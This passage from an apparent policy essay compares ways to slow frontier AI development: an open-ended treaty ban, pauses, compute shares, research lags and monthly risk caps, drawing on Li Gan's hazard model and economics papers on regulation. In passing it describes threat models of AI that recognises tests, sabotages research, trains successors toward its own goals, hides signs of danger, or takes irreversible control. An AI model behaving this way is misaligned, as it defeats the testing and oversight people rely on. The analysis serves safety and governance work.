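The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift its restrictions once researchers had spent years solving AI alignment problems, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and strong controls were in place against misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Governments could also require solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues do not list public support, the second condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

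Under the draft, the council can amend the treaty by consensus, so lifting the ban would effectively require both the United States and China to agree. This would prevent a government from resuming research too early on its own, but it would also let either country keep the ban in place after the danger had passed, perhaps because its rival had more to gain from AI. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but no part of the treaty would expire if they disagreed. NIH was slow to relax its DNA rules even though it didn't need any foreign government's consent.

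Scher and colleagues prefer an open-ended ban because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could still choose to shorten the ban. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk considerably, but say it might also end before the alignment work was done.

The scientific condition may be even harder to meet than the political one. Researchers could build a long record of success only on models the treaty allows, and a method that controls those models might fail on a superintelligence that can tell it is being tested. The ban would also leave fewer people with recent experience building advanced AI, and any consensus would need their judgement.

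Another suggested condition would partly solve this problem. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might set up a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. It could make slightly stronger models one at a time and stop if a safety method began to fail, while the ban continued for everyone else. Reviewers would still have to approve the project's first model beyond the old limits before anyone could build and test it.

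## Risk ceilings and fixed pauses compared in a calculated model

A treaty could take years to negotiate, but the US government could slow American AI companies on its own. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that later estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay, proposed four ways to do so. One is a cap on the risk a company may create each month. This is a numerical form of conditional permission, since the company may develop its models only as fast as it can keep them safe. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a mathematical model to compare this cap with pauses and other fixed rules. Under his main assumptions, the cap reduces the risk of catastrophe less than most of the alternatives.

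### Four ways to slow a company down

The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has a better rule ready.

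Another option is to require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish most of the safety research. Auditors may struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be paying for discoveries that it mostly had to share with competitors.

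The group also suggests a lag, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or train its successor to serve its own goals. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast might accept the rule, because if they are right it will have little effect.

The group prefers the monthly cap, if a government could run it competently. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk a company will create over a coming period, and the company would have to stay below, say, 1% a month. That is a very high limit by ordinary standards. US aviation regulators allow a chance of catastrophic failure of at most 1 in 1 billion per flight hour. But unlike a pause, which treats careful and careless companies alike, a cap would reward a company for anything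 that made its work safer, such as choosing a design that people can inspect more easily or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

The break-even model compared a ban with review for one average proposal. Gan's paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company month by month, from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In this model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control.

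The hazard is the rate at which this catastrophe happens per month, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, for example, gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Some of the hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability. Gan calls this state hazard, and it builds up with every month the model is in use. The rest is step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. A company that only slows development faces the same step hazard and more months of state hazard. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if something useful happens in the extra time.

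In the model, the useful thing is safety research. It produces safety knowledge, *S*, which includes methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. If *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* the step hazard per unit of capability, and *v* the speed at which capability rises, the total hazard is

$$(h + kv)\,e^{-S}$$

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, meaning how much safety knowledge a month of it produces. If productivity is high, a company can meet a strict cap with little delay, but if it is low, the same cap could hold the company back for years. A pause has a known length, but its effect on risk also depends on this unknown productivity.

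### Where the inputs come from

Gan took his main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A good system of risk caps might reduce that chance to about 40%. If the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, so Gan allows a delay of up to 12 months.

He calculated productivity from these figures by treating the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. This implies that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a rate he calls the fitted productivity.

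All of these inputs are judgements, and the group said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger from other people, including forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. His calculations show what follows if the example is right, but add no evidence that it is.

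### At least 17 months of safety research

Gan asks whether a government can keep two promises at once. The first is that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three leading companies. The second is that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 2.9 months for each halving. With less rounding, the total is

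$$5.84 \times 2.94 \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

Development may take at most 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. Lower productivity lengthens the 17.2 months in proportion, so the research fits into 30 months only if productivity is at least

$$\frac{17.2}{30} \approx 0.57$$

of the fitted value. At half the fitted value the research would take 34 months, and no rule of any design could keep both promises. Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it assumes that the company does nothing but safety research for all 30 months and somehow develops its models as well.

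The result does not depend on the 75% figure as long as the ceiling changes with it. If full speed carried only a 10% risk, the matching ceiling would be 0.0037 a month, and the required productivity would still be 0.57 times the fitted value.

### Safety research first, then the usual schedule

Gan found a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. For the first year, the company stops improving its models and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its full-speed schedule, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by then the company has four times as much. It therefore needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to do the capability research it had planned, and it uses the rest for safety research.

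At that minimum productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% applies at the fitted productivity, where the plan leaves a 2% risk. If safety research were less productive than that and the models just as dangerous, the risk at full speed would be higher than 75%, so Gan's comparison slightly understates the plan's advantage.

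Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received over five years. The loss is uneven, because they receive no services for the first 30 months. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%. A regulator who was sure that productivity was no lower than the fitted value could choose a milder version that starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and a risk of 8% would remain.

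The plan relies on lessons from weaker models continuing to protect people from stronger ones. Michael Cohen doubts that they will when agents can recognise tests. If half of the safety knowledge became useless as capability rose, the plan would need productivity to be about 7% higher than the fitted value, and a regulator using Gan's estimate could no longer promise that it would work.

The company takes a fixed pause and then follows a fixed schedule, without adjusting its speed to the hazard. The plan keeps the hazard below the ceiling, a test it must pass in advance.

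### Why the cap does worse on its own

Gan also simulated a ceiling that works as a monthly cap might in practice. The company develops at full speed until its hazard reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety research. He set this rule and most of the others to use the full 12 months of delay. The table shows the risk that remains under each rule, first at the fitted productivity and then at a quarter of it. For the lower productivity, he rescaled the hazards so that full speed would still carry a 75% risk.

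| Rule | Risk at fitted productivity | Risk at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety research | 20% | 54% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, with no delay | 46% | 68% |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Monthly ceiling | 65% | Over 99% |
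| Lag on the models used for research | 68% | 87% |

The ceiling does badly because it slows the company so late. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and the hazard does not reach the ceiling until month 13. By then, the company's models are already dangerous, and slowing down exposes people to them for longer. Safety research done early, while the models are weak, reduces every later hazard.

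A monthly cap also allows a lot of total risk. If the hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the cumulative hazard would be about 1.48. That gives a 77% probability of catastrophe, which is higher than at full speed. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the probability directly.

This ranking could easily change. Gan tried ten versions of the model, and the ceiling beat every other rule in two of them, one in which stronger AI models make safety research more productive and one in which more computing power does. In the second, the ceiling leaves a risk of only about 1%. The AI Futures Project similarly wants most of the slowdown to come late, because more capable AI could then help with alignment. When to slow down therefore depends largely on whether the most useful safety research has to wait for stronger AI models, and on whether anyone could trust those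 models to do it.

The simulation may also underestimate the cap's benefits. The simulated company can respond only by slowing down and moving computing power, while a real one could also choose a safer design or withdraw a bad model. The AI Futures Project expected these responses when it guessed that a cap would leave a 40% risk.

A pause can also increase the risk if it comes late. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause raises the risk by about 8 percentage points when it starts in month 15, but lowers it by about 5 points when it comes at the start. The early pause helps because computing power keeps growing and the company later passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. That benefit disappears if moving faster makes each step more dangerous, as people who worry about a sudden burst of progress after a pause expect.

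### A number nobody can measure

An auditor can check a pause or a minimum share from records of what a company's computers were doing. To enforce a ceiling, someone has to estimate the chance that the company will cause a catastrophe next month, and that estimate cannot come from past experience. By the rule for clean trials, it would take about 61 months without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 0.0492 a month. That is twice as long as the whole period may last. The hazard would also have to stay constant throughout, but in the full-speed scenario it rises about 250-fold in 18 months.

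The assessors would have to rely on judgement instead. METR has examined the leading companies from the inside, but the AI Futures Project points out that METR's risk report contained no quantitative estimates, which a cap would require. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press assessors for low risk estimates, and warns that a government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a limit on computing power that applies to everyone.

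Fixed rules don't require the monthly measurement, but the underlying uncertainty remains. Gan concludes that the most useful evidence would show how much safety research reduces hazard and how well its lessons apply to stronger models. Researchers could start collecting this evidence under any of these rules.

### What earlier economics assumes about learning

Gan compares the choice between a ceiling and a pause to a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974. A tax on an activity fixes its price but leaves its quantity uncertain, while a quota does the reverse. In Weitzman's basic problem, the regulator chooses once, learns nothing afterwards and faces no irreversible harm. A quota is better when the harm from each extra unit rises more steeply than the cost of avoiding it. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof similarly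 recommends a hard cap on the computing power that companies use for research, to guard against dangers that could appear suddenly, and a progressive tax below the cap for dangers that grow smoothly.

For a catastrophe, this reasoning favours fixing the risk, as a ceiling does. But a quota works because regulators can count what it limits, such as tonnes of pollution, and they cannot count existential risk. A long delay might also do great harm if a less careful rival took the lead.

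Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, added learning and irreversibility in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, people learn about a new technology simply because time passes without a disaster. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster after ten years on average. After ten years without a disaster, they put the chance at 27%, and after thirty, at about 5%. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it.

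The best policy is then to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do least harm, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. A faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption, because it could do more damage as its abilities grow, and a short delay matters little when the eventual benefits are so large. Ideally, a government would tax each industry's use of the technology according to the harm that use might do. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a government that cannot do this can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

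This supports a moratorium with an exit condition, but only if people learn something by waiting. In the model, people learn just as quickly whether one industry adopts the technology or all of them do. That assumption may be reasonable for the misuse of chatbots, but people would not learn whether mirror bacteria can spread through a forest by going thirty years without making any.

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies the opposite situation, in which evidence comes only from research that a company pays for. The company wants approval whatever the results, while a regulator wants to approve only a good product. Approval is irreversible.

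A regulator who can always ask for one more test does worse than one who commits to a standard at the start. The company expects the demands to grow, so it gives up on research too early. If the regulator commits to a somewhat lower standard, the company keeps testing, and both are better off. This supports telling AI companies in advance exactly what a safety case must show.

If research or delay is costly enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that it is better still to let the company decide when to stop testing and make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. The regulator can still refuse. If a good approval gains 1 unit and a bad one loses 1,000, the regulator will accept only when at least 99.9% confident that the product is good. The model also assumes that research costs money but can do no harm before approval. This is harder to accept for AI, because a successor experiment could itself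 cause the catastrophe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for learning both by doing and by waiting, and assume that nobody can scale a technology back down. In their model, a regulator oversees a company that gives too little weight to the harm, or too much to its own gains, and that may know more than the regulator. The best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

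A company may go slower than the limit. Since it is more willing to take risks than the regulator, its caution suggests that it has learned something bad, and the regulator would want it to hold back too. The speed limit therefore gives the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company knows or wants. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon partway through. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper that covers only learning by doing, reached a simpler rule that combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

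A regulator can set a speed limit without an agreed estimate of the monthly hazard, but it must still decide how far the next step may go and be able to tell how far the company has gone. If the regulator measured only computing power, the limit would weaken as algorithms improved, and so would the treaty's limit. Small steps also protect people only if a dangerous technology shows signs of danger before it is too late to stop, and a strategic agent might hide those signs.
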